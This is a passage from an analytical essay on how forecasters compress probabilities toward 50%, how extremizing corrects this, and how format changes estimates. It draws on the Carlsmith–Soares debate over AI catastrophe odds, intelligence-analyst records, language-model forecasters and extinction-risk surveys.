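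Much of the dispute is about AI and people, not arithmetic. Soares doubts that the world will get a useful warning, because few systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also thinks people would waste a warning if they got one, as he believes they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed out that the public had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island.

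Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's estimate reflected the multiple-stage fallacy. Six premises near 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, and three to about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares feared that it came mostly from the multi-premise format.

Carlsmith's own short version is evidence against the strongest form of this charge, that the format determined his answer. If it had, cutting six premises to three should have raised his estimate to about 12.5%, but the estimate came to 4.6%. This is a weak test, because he already knew his first answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

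Soares tried the reverse on himself. He predicted that his total would fall if he gave a probability for each of the six premises, then wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Each of the two 95% figures in his short version had become about 90% when he split it up. This is one person's quick guess, and he expected the result, but the fall is consistent with compression, even though he was willing to write 100% twice.

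### Whether catastrophe or survival needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's appendix also states the argument in reverse. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if people can't build APS systems, have no strong incentive to build them, or can make them safe without much extra difficulty, or if any of three further conditions holds. He gave the six conditions probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier ones don't hold. The chance that at least one holds is 95%.

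Soares objected that this is the same calculation with the labels changed. Someone who gives each of six escapes a 50% chance will find a 98% chance of survival, just as someone who gives each of six premises a 50% chance will find a 2% chance of catastrophe. As a different test, he listed three things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. A cautious person might give them 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own figures. He used them to show that an outcome tends to get a low probability when it is described as requiring several things to all happen.

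Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy version of the problem. This matters a great deal to the total. Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold, and has a 30% chance when any of them fails. The overall chance of survival is then

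0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 46%

A list of conditions for survival can therefore overstate the danger if it omits some ways to survive. A list of premises for catastrophe can likewise understate the danger, but Carlsmith thought that his omitted fairly little. Any such catastrophe requires AI systems that seek power, do great damage and end up in control, so the main omissions were cases where people blundered even though incentives were weak or safety was easy. He doubted that these made up more than half the risk. If he is right, adding them would at most double his 5%, still far below 77%.

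Carlsmith also rejected the idea that any argument can be made conjunctive or disjunctive at will. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith thought the skill was in finding a subject's real divisions and making any shared cause a separate premise. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought the argument for survival was conjunctive.

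Carlsmith's fourth premise also contains a disjunction, because it needs only *some* deployed systems to do serious harm. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing such harm, the chance that at least one would is 64%. A forecaster who pictures one typical developer may start from 5% and adjust too little, as people do when they judge draws from a jar of marbles. Real developers copy each other's methods and face the same regulators, so their failures wouldn't be independent. The chance should therefore be lower than 64%, but it could still be well above 5%.

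The two men came closest to agreement on correlation. Carlsmith saw little reason to expect a link between when APS systems arrive and how hard they are to make safe. He thought the most plausible source of correlation was that some people might understand the whole subject better than others. If the first few premises come true as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, that is a reason to trust their views on the rest.

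One can therefore also estimate the total by asking how likely it is that the pessimists are right, an approach Carlsmith sketched in his replies. Soares's last two figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe once people can build APS systems. Suppose a reader gives the first premise Carlsmith's 65% and thinks there is a 10% chance that Soares is right about the rest. That possibility alone contributes 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 5.9%, which is more than the product of Carlsmith's six premises. A reader who gives Soares a 1% chance gets only 0.6% from it. The calculation doesn't show who is right, but it can reveal an inconsistency when someone takes the pessimists fairly seriously and still gets a very small total by multiplying the premises.

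### Undoing the compression

If everyone's answers were compressed with g = 0.7 and a crossover at 50%, dividing the log-odds of each premise by 0.7 would recover the underlying beliefs. The 0.7 is the same illustrative value as before, and nobody has measured g for these forecasters.

| | Total from stated premises | Total after undoing compression |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.05% |
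| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Soares | 77% | 90% |

Carlsmith's total hardly changes because some of his estimates are above 50% and others are below it. His 65% becomes 71% and his 80% becomes 88%, but his two 40% estimates each become 36%. The superforecasters' total falls mainly because their estimate for the fifth premise drops from 5% to 1.5%. Soares's estimates are all above 50%, so they all rise.

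The correction pushes the three totals further apart. Carlsmith's total was about 25 times the superforecasters' before the correction and is about 120 times theirs after it. Compression alone therefore can't explain the disagreement, and if these people all compressed their answers equally, they disagree more than their original totals show.

A different value of g wouldn't help. With the crossover at 50%, no correction can raise Carlsmith's total above about 5.6%, because a stronger one pushes both of his 40% figures toward zero. The correction also can't bring his 40% for the fifth premise close to Soares's 95%, because it never moves a number across 50%. Moving the crossover has a larger effect on Carlsmith's total, which becomes 13% with the crossover at 25% and g still at 0.7. The superforecasters' total stays at about 0.2%, and Soares's becomes 93%.

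Another problem is that the direction of the correction depends on how the argument is divided into premises. The same formula that raised the total on Carlsmith's six-premise version lowers it from 4.6% to 2.5% on his three-premise version, even though both versions describe the same person's beliefs. Anyone who wants to correct such an estimate has to know which questions the person thought about directly and which numbers they derived from the others.

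Many of the superforecasters also showed no reluctance to give extreme answers. In the first round, 12 of the 21 gave at least one premise a probability of 1% or less, or 99% or more. One gave a 0.001% chance that misaligned systems would do $1 trillion of damage, even assuming that people had strong reasons to build APS systems and that safe ones were much harder to build. Those are odds of 100,000 to 1 against, on a question with no track record. People who gave such odds about causes of death were wrong far more often than they expected, so it might be better to move some of these answers toward 50% than away from it.

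Later work also points to real differences in belief that correcting anyone's log-odds wouldn't remove. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics mostly wanted answers to different questions. The most informative questions for the worried group were about how to make AI systems safe, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, settling one group's questions wouldn't have persuaded the other. The two groups disagreed less about longer periods, so part of the dispute was about timing.

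### Long lists of ways to fail

Sceptics can reply that listing many possible routes to a catastrophe can make it look too likely, just as listing many necessary steps can make it look too unlikely.

Compression inflates the total risk from such a list, as it did for the machine with ten parts. Soares's test can fail in the same way. If survival needs ten things to go right and each has a 99.5% chance, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving. Someone who thinks it arrogant to go above 90% on any of them will put that chance at 35% or less.

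Writers about AI risk seldom add up an explicit list. More often they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the reader to conclude that the risk is high, which makes the error harder to find. A list with numbers lets a critic check whether two routes are the same one described twice, whether a route's probability should be 0.5% or 0.005%, and whether the list is complete. People shown a short list of reasons why a car won't start badly underestimated how likely the missing ones were, so a sceptic's short list of dangers may be no more reliable than a pessimist's long one.

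### Checking a finished chain

The simplest check is to estimate the whole directly and compare the answer with the product. This works only if the forecaster makes the direct estimate first, or at least without calculating. The dozen or so superforecasters who reported their own product as their total had no separate estimate to compare with it. A gap between the two numbers is also as hard to interpret here as in the laboratory. One of the report's other reviewers gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the whole at 65%. The higher figure could be a sensible allowance for other routes to catastrophe and for premise probabilities compressed toward the middle, or it could be the usual overestimate of a conjunction.

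Merging premises can show whether the number of steps affects the answer. Carlsmith and Soares both tried this, but each already knew his earlier answer. A fairer test would randomly assign one group to the six-premise version and another to the three-premise version. If the groups' typical totals differed by much, the format would be responsible. The shorter version wouldn't necessarily be better, though, because, as Carlsmith points out, a single broad question can hide how many separate things have to happen.

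Asking people about survival as well as catastrophe can reveal whether wording influences their estimates and whether they compress those estimates toward 50%. If one group estimates the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises and another estimates the probabilities of their opposites, each pair of answers should add up to 100%. Any other total would show that the wording influenced people, which is what Carlsmith intended his reversed version to detect. He suspected that some people think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability. But this test would not detect compression, because estimates of 40% and 60%, for example, would move toward 50% by the same amount and still add up to 100%. Soares's separate list of conditions for survival is better at exposing compression, provided that the forecaster also estimates the chance of surviving without those conditions.

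The most informative check is possible once a premise is no longer in doubt. AI progress has largely settled the first premise, more than 40 years before Carlsmith's deadline. For example, forecasting is a skill that matters for strategy, and in 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Setting only the first premise to 100% raises Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to 7.9%, the superforecasters' from 0.21% to 0.26%, and Soares's from 77% to 90%. If companies' heavy spending on AI agents settles the second premise too, Carlsmith's total rises to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.29%.

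Those figures depend on the later estimates being properly conditional, so that the first premise coming true shouldn't change them. That can't be quite right, because the estimates covered every date up to 2070, and an early arrival raises the risk on both Carlsmith's and Soares's views. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise relied partly on having up to 50 years to work on safety, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

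Forecasters should therefore estimate the remaining premises again and explain any changes. Raising the third premise from 40% to 55% because there has been less time to prepare is a response to new information. But if a forecaster raises it to 80% and the only reason they can give is how capable the systems have become, then when they wrote 40% they had probably not imagined a world in which people could build such systems.

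## Correcting forecasts after they are made

If a forecaster's answers are consistently too close to 50%, an analyst can later move them toward 0% or 100% without consulting the forecaster. Statisticians call this extremizing. It has improved several large sets of forecasts, but nearly all of them were for single events. Extremizing a chained estimate is harder because the result depends on whether the analyst corrects the component probabilities or the overall estimate.

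### Underconfident intelligence analysts

Intelligence services rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, partly because analysts seldom put numbers on them. One exception was the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts attached probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports but left the probabilities out of the finished versions. In one forecast, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

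*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 3,881 judgments from these reports. Of these, 2,315 were forecasts that didn't depend on another event happening first, and 1,943 of those had a numerical probability. Two outside experts found a clear outcome for about 80% of the numerical forecasts, and a few more exclusions left 1,514.

The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their stated probabilities were typically 12.7 percentage points away from how often the events happened, mostly because the analysts were underconfident and gave probabilities too close to 50%. Even so, they gave few answers between 40% and 60%. They were more underconfident on hard questions, which usually make people overconfident, and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect a professional norm of caution, since analysts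 have to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and officials.

The scale may have caused some of the compression. It had only nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. An analyst who thought something was 97% likely had to choose between 90% and 100%.

To correct the forecasts, Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

corrected p = p^a / (p^a + (1−p)^a)

The correction formula raises the odds to the power a, which multiplies the log-odds by a. An exponent above 1 moves every probability away from 50%, and an exponent of 1 changes nothing. Setting a to 1/g reverses the compression formula used in the earlier examples. Karmarkar used the same formula in 1978 to describe how people weight probabilities when they make choices.

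Mandel and Barnes tried exponents from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and 2.2 worked best. That exponent turns a forecast of 60% into 71%, 75% into 92%, and 90% into 99.2%. The typical gap between forecasts and frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.2.

The gain looks smaller on the Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. The analysts averaged 0.074, and the correction lowers that to about 0.060. Poor calibration accounted for only 0.016 of the original score. The rest depends on how well the analysts distinguished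 events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and making their forecasts more extreme can't improve that.

Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent and measured the gain on the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They advised other intelligence organizations not to copy the correction before studying their own forecasts. They also pointed out that policymakers who know an analyst is cautious may already read "90%" as near certainty. If so, they would adjust a number that had already been corrected. Applying an exponent of 2.2 twice turns 90% into 99.998%.

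In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes translated verbal forecasts such as "likely" into numbers. Like the numerical forecasts, the 2,013 verbal forecasts they could code this way were well calibrated overall but underconfident.

### Why a crowd's average is too cautious

Extremizing became well known through the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a series of forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), an early report from the team, compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 2,000 people. Of the statistical adjustments the team tried, moving the average away from 50% helped the most. The team used exponents of 3 to 4, which turn an average of 70% into 93 to 97%.

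The project's later method also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that this method beat the simple average by as much as 60%. Extremizing accounts for only part of that improvement.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain why averages need this correction in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that, near the ends of the scale, random errors toward the middle change a probability more than equally large log-odds errors toward the end. Suppose an event has a 95% chance, and two forecasters make errors of the same size in log-odds, in opposite directions. One says 99% and the other 78.5%. Their average is 88.7%, the same figure that compression produced for each step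 of the ten-step project. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 95%. An analyst who averages log-odds or uses the median largely avoids this problem.

The other reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that favors the event by 4 to 1. Each correctly says 80%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the ratios to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But the average, the median and the average of the log-odds are all 80%, and reaching 94% requires squaring the odds. Comparing the median with the mean can help separate the two reasons, because the median removes most of the first effect but none of the second.

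Ungar and colleagues make a similar point about uninformed forecasters. If half the forecasters know that an event has a 90% chance and the uninformed half say 50%, the average is 70%. An exponent of about 2.6 would restore the 90%. Weighting forecasters by their self-rated expertise barely helped, because they were poor at judging how much they knew compared with everyone else.

People's reluctance to give extreme answers can add to both effects. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites earlier studies in which this reluctance also made the average less extreme.

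In the example with two pieces of evidence, both forecasters are well calibrated, and only their average is compressed. Applying the exponent of 2 to one person's answer would turn a correct 80% into an overconfident 94%. Mellers and colleagues similarly note that individuals are often overconfident, while the average of many forecasts can understate what the group knows. Chained estimates such as Carlsmith's and Kaufman's come from one person, so an exponent fitted to a crowd's average is poorly suited to correcting them.

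### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) argue that the right exponent depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If the two forecasters at 80% had read the same article and knew nothing else, 80% would be correct and extremizing would make it worse. If half of each forecaster's evidence, measured in log-odds, came from a shared article and half from separate research, the combined odds would be 8 to 1, or 89%, and the right exponent would be 1.5. Ungar and colleagues also suggest that a group whose members all give the same number may need no correction.

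The formula can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because its crossover is fixed at 50%. Suppose 10% of events of some kind happen, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25. Both say 20%, and their combined evidence justifies 36%. Extremizing 20% with an exponent of 2 gives 6%. Both forecasters had moved up from 10%, but the formula lowers any forecast below 50%. In a chain with several unlikely steps, this mistake could make the overall probability far too small.

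Another mistake is to take g from a laboratory experiment and use 1/g as the exponent. Experiments usually measure the average answer people give when the true chance is known, but correcting a forecast requires knowing how often events happen when the forecaster gives a particular answer. In the earlier example of a noisy forecaster, events with a 90% chance received an average answer of 75%, which corresponds to a g of 0.5 and suggests an exponent of 2. That exponent would raise the forecaster's 90% answers to 98.8%. But only 75% of the events that the forecaster rated at 90% happened, so the right exponent for those answers is 0.5.

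Even a correction fitted to real outcomes may not work on new questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tried to limit this risk by using a method with only one adjustable number, and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even one adjustable number gives the analyst some freedom to fit the past. The exponent that was best in hindsight isn't necessarily one anyone could have picked in advance.

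### Language models that hedge

Some language models also give answers too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built mainly on OpenAI's 2025 model o3. Ten copies of the model search the news and make separate forecasts, another copy tries to resolve their disagreements, and a formula corrects the result.

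The forecasts needed correcting because the models hedged. Alur and colleagues write that a model might give 60% to an event with an 85% chance, and 95% to an event that is certain to happen, on the grounds that something unexpected could occur. In one case, o3 had to estimate the chance that César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, it put the chance of someone breaking it at about 0.13% a week, or 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for the Paris Olympics and a possible problem with Wikipedia's updates, and lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

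Their other example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, after finding that it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but 60% may have been a good forecast.

Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from the stage of training in which human ratings shape a model's answers. Changing the model's instructions hardly helped, but Platt scaling did. This method, published by John Platt in 1999, multiplies the log-odds by one number and can also add another. Alur and colleagues show that without the added number, it is the same as extremizing. The added number moves the crossover away from 50%.

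The correction was tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with known outcomes. To avoid fitting the exponent to those questions, it was set to the square root of 3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. The correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140, slightly behind the superforecasters' 0.1110, to 0.1076, slightly ahead. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions instead improved the score only to 0.1104, a little over half the gain.

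Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, and an exponent of 1.72 worked best. The median of several people's forecasts can be too cautious because each person has different evidence, so this doesn't mean that each superforecaster hedged like a language model.

### Whether newer models still hedge

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall improvement from applying Platt scaling to forecasts from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests on another model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier index by 0.7 points when the model could see human or market forecasts, and by 1.5 points when it couldn't. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The gain that Alur and colleagues reported is about 1.0 point on this scale.

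Hedging therefore varies between language models, and a correction that helped o3 may do nothing for another model. But Murphy's result for Gemini doesn't show that all its forecasts were well calibrated, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. Murphy reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of statistics. One exponent for both would make one group worse, so Murphy also tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each source. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on Kimi K2.5, with gains of 1.0 and 1.8 points. Neither study covers the stronger models released since.

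Software can also compress a model's forecasts. Murphy's system raises forecasts below 2% to 2% and lowers those above 98% to 98% when it submits them. This limits the damage from a single overconfident answer, but if ten steps each have a 99.9% chance, it lowers the estimate for the whole chain from 99% to 82%. Extremizing can't fully undo this, because a submitted 98% could have started as 98% or as 99.99%.

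Failed runs can distort an average in the same way as people who write "50" to mean that they don't know. Some of Murphy's experiments recorded a crashed run as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and one crashes, the average drops to 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

### Correcting the steps or the total

An analyst who averages forecasters' log-odds can extremize before or after averaging and get the same answer, because the formula only multiplies the log-odds by a constant. The order matters when the analyst averages the probabilities themselves. Ungar and colleagues got much better results by averaging first, partly because a single answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, which multiplying by a constant can't change.

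With chained estimates, the analyst should correct each component before multiplying them together. In the ten-step project with g = 0.7, multiplying the log-odds of each step by 1/0.7, or 1.43, brings each step from 88.7% back to 95% and the total from 30% back to 60%. Applying the same correction to the 30% total instead gives 23%, which is even further from 60%.

| Event | True chance | Uncorrected estimate | After correcting each component | After correcting only the total |
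|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 95% steps all succeed | 60% | 30% | 60% | 23% |
| Three 10% steps all succeed | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| At least one of ten 1% failures | 9.6% | 32% | 9.6% | 26% |
| At least one of a hundred 0.1% failures | 9.5% | 55% | 9.5% | 57% |

Extremizing moves a number away from 50%. In the first and last rows, the compressed components had put the total on the wrong side of 50%, so extremizing the total moves it in the wrong direction. In the other two rows, the total moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

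An analyst who sees only the total can't tell how far to correct it, because that depends on how many steps went into it and how likely each one was. Splitting the same project into 5, 10 or 20 steps gave totals of 38%, 30% and 22%, and all three should be corrected to 60%. A more flexible formula wouldn't solve the problem if it still used only the total.

Correcting the component probabilities is also risky, because any error in the exponent compounds across the steps. The next table shows the effect of different exponents on ten steps that a forecaster has put at 88.7% each.

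| Exponent | Where it comes from | Each step becomes | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No correction | 88.7% | 30% |
| 1.43 | The right value if g is 0.7 | 95.0% | 60% |
| 1.73 | AIA Forecaster | 97.3% | 76% |
| 2.2 | Canadian analysts | 98.9% | 90% |
| 3 | Good Judgment Project, low end | 99.8% | 98% |

The exponents in the last three rows all improved the forecasts that researchers used them on, but here they give chained estimates ranging from 76% to 98%. If the forecaster's original 88.7% was accurate, the correct chained estimate is 30%, and every correction in the table moves the estimate further from that figure.

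Rounding corrected forecasts can distort a chain even more. Mandel and Barnes tested a simpler version of their correction that used only the nine values on the analysts' scale, so 90% became 100%. It did almost as well as the exact formula, with a typical gap of 4.6 points instead of 4.2, and is fine for a report on one event. But in a chain of ten steps at 90%, it raises the overall probability to 100%, which leaves no possibility of failure. The same chain comes to 35% without correction and 92% with the exact correction.

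### Too few rare events

An analyst could fit an exponent to the forecaster's own record instead of borrowing one. This works best in the middle of the scale, where outcomes are most informative, and worst for the very high and very low probabilities that make up many chained estimates.

If a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 1% chance and one happens, the result matches the forecasts exactly but is also compatible with true chances from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The corresponding exponents run from 1.8, which would mean strong compression, to 0.6, which would mean that the forecaster is badly overconfident. For events with a 0.1% chance, the forecaster would need about 3,000 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen. The Canadian record provides no evidence about forecasts this low, because the lowest nonzero probability on the analysts' scale was 10%.

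The Brier score adds to the problem because it changes very little with errors at the ends of the scale. Alur and colleagues found that the largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. They calculated that when an event happens, a forecast of 99.9% scores only 0.000024 better than one of 99.5%. In a chain of ten such steps, the same change cuts the estimated chance of failure from 4.9% to 1.0%.

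An exponent that improves the overall score can therefore worsen extreme forecasts that were already good. Suppose a model gives 70% to events that happen 81% of the time, but its 2% forecasts are exactly right. An exponent of 1.73 corrects the 70% but lowers the 2% to 0.12%. On the Brier score, the gain from correcting one 70% forecast offsets the loss from distorting about 36 of the 2% forecasts, so the analyst would see an improvement. But if a machine has ten independent parts that each have a 2% chance of failing, the estimated chance of at least one failure drops from 18% to 1.2%.

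The analyst also has to assume that the distortion has the same shape at the ends of the scale as in the middle. In Zihlmann's model, a 30% weight on a default of 50% turns a true 1% into 15.7%, and correcting that with an exponent of 1.43 lowers it only to 8.3%. For ten independent parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, the corrected estimates would put the chance of at least one failure at 58%, when the true figure is 9.6%.

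Most steps in a chain are also conditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded them from their study, and Alur and colleagues' system doesn't handle them. ForecastBench has a version with questions about combinations of events, but Alur and colleagues used the version without these questions because that version included human forecasts for comparison.

Records of conditional forecasts would take longer to build. If each of the first four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, only one chain in 16 gets far enough to test the forecast for the fifth. If each has a 10% chance, only one in 10,000 does.

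## Asking for extinction risk in percentages and in odds

Forecasts of very rare events are hard to correct afterward because so few of the events happen. An analyst may do better to ask for odds instead of percentages. When researchers tried this in a survey about human extinction, the typical answer fell by a factor of 750,000.

### The tournament and the public survey

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They forecast alone, then tried to persuade one another on an online platform.

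The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of argument didn't materially change either group's forecasts.

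FRI also surveyed ordinary people about the same risks, recruiting several hundred through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the survey in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He first wondered whether the experts and superforecasters had been worth asking.

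The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities. People answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. The same people gave both answers, yet anyone who multiplied each one by the value of preventing extinction would reach opposite conclusions.

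The compression formula does not easily explain a gap this large. If people believed 1 in 15 million and wrote 5%, g would be 0.18, which is even stronger compression than in YouGov's questions about small minorities. With g = 0.7, they would have written about 1 in 105,000. Zihlmann's mixture of a belief and a default explains the gap easily, because a weight of only 10% on a default of 50% turns any tiny probability into about 5%. A belief of 1 in 1,000 becomes 5.1%, and a belief of 1 in 15 million becomes 5.0%. If that is what happened, we can learn almost nothing from the percentages about how small people thought the risk was.

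### Format or examples

FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change lowered the estimates. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format alone would be enough, because people usually see odds like "1 in a million" with lotteries and percentages with things like elections, where most numbers fall between 5 and 95. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low, but a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high. Another reader expected the examples to matter more, offered a small bet on it, and proposed an experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning.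 The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter more, the group using percentages should give lower estimates.

Some independent evidence suggests that format matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites research in which people found a risk less threatening as "5%" than as "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey that a risk is small can therefore state a higher probability as a percentage than as odds. But that research concerns how people react to a number they are given, and the same effect probably can't account for a factor of 750,000.

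The examples clearly had some influence. In follow-up work, Karger's team removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. They apparently used their "1 in X" to mean "as unlikely as anything on the list".

A simpler experiment would leave out the examples. The researchers could tell people who wrote 5% that this means 1 in 20, and ask whether they still agree with it. If most of them then gave a much lower answer, the change would be due to the format alone.

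### Which answer people believe

Karger suspects that people who name a small probability often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. If an optimist can say 15%, members of the public who say 5% might mean that they almost dismiss the risk.

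Two surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities seem to support this, but their results may not conflict at all, because they asked about different periods. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates that the median American adult would give a 15% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An earlier survey offered verbal answers instead, and 66% chose "not at all likely" for the next ten years. For the next 50 years, 46% chose that answer, which is close to the half of the public who would give less than 15% by 2100.

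The answer of 1 in 15 million also has problems. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). If he is right, the risk from asteroids alone is 15 times the public's estimate for all causes together. Another estimate, based on the moon's craters, puts the asteroid risk at only about 1 in 300 million this century, so the asteroid risk alone doesn't show that the public's answer is too low. But the total also has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Anyone who gives 1 in 15 million must be almost certain both that none of these will kill everyone and that their reasoning about all of them is sound.

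Perhaps most respondents had no numerical belief that either question could uncover, but still had a view about the relative sizes of the risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in percentages and 50% in odds, even though the medians themselves changed by nearly six orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence, since the medians may come from different people, and people who chose the lowest number on the list for both questions would make the comparison less clear.

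Researchers could learn more by asking people to compare extinction with familiar events. The chance of rolling two sixes with two dice is 1 in 36, or 2.8%. Someone who writes 5% for extinction but thinks it less likely than two sixes doesn't believe the 5%. If they also think it more likely than tossing 20 heads in a row with a fair coin (about 1 in a million), they don't believe 1 in 15 million either.

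### Whether experts and superforecasters would move as far

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the list of rare events on experts or superforecasters. In a personal comment on the announcement, an FRI employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a change of format could move superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, and both groups would still be less affected than the public.

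The wording of a question affects experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about future milestones. Some gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave the probability of the event by a certain year. Both questions ask for the same forecast, but the answers differed on every prediction question. In a later survey, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations. Tasks and occupations aren't quite the same, so part of that 69-year gap may be reasonable.

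The tournament's background material on AI extinction also gave forecasters reference points. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5% and none below 0.05%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. They may have been reluctant to give figures far from those listed, or they may have had good reasons to agree with them. Superforecasters saw the same material and ended at a median of 0.38%.

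Superforecasters were also willing to write very small percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 3 to 6% of the answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave at least two thirds of those zeros. The percentage format evidently didn't keep these people above 1%. It might still have affected the many others who stopped at 1% or 0.1%, but only an experiment could show how much.

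### Formats tested against known answers

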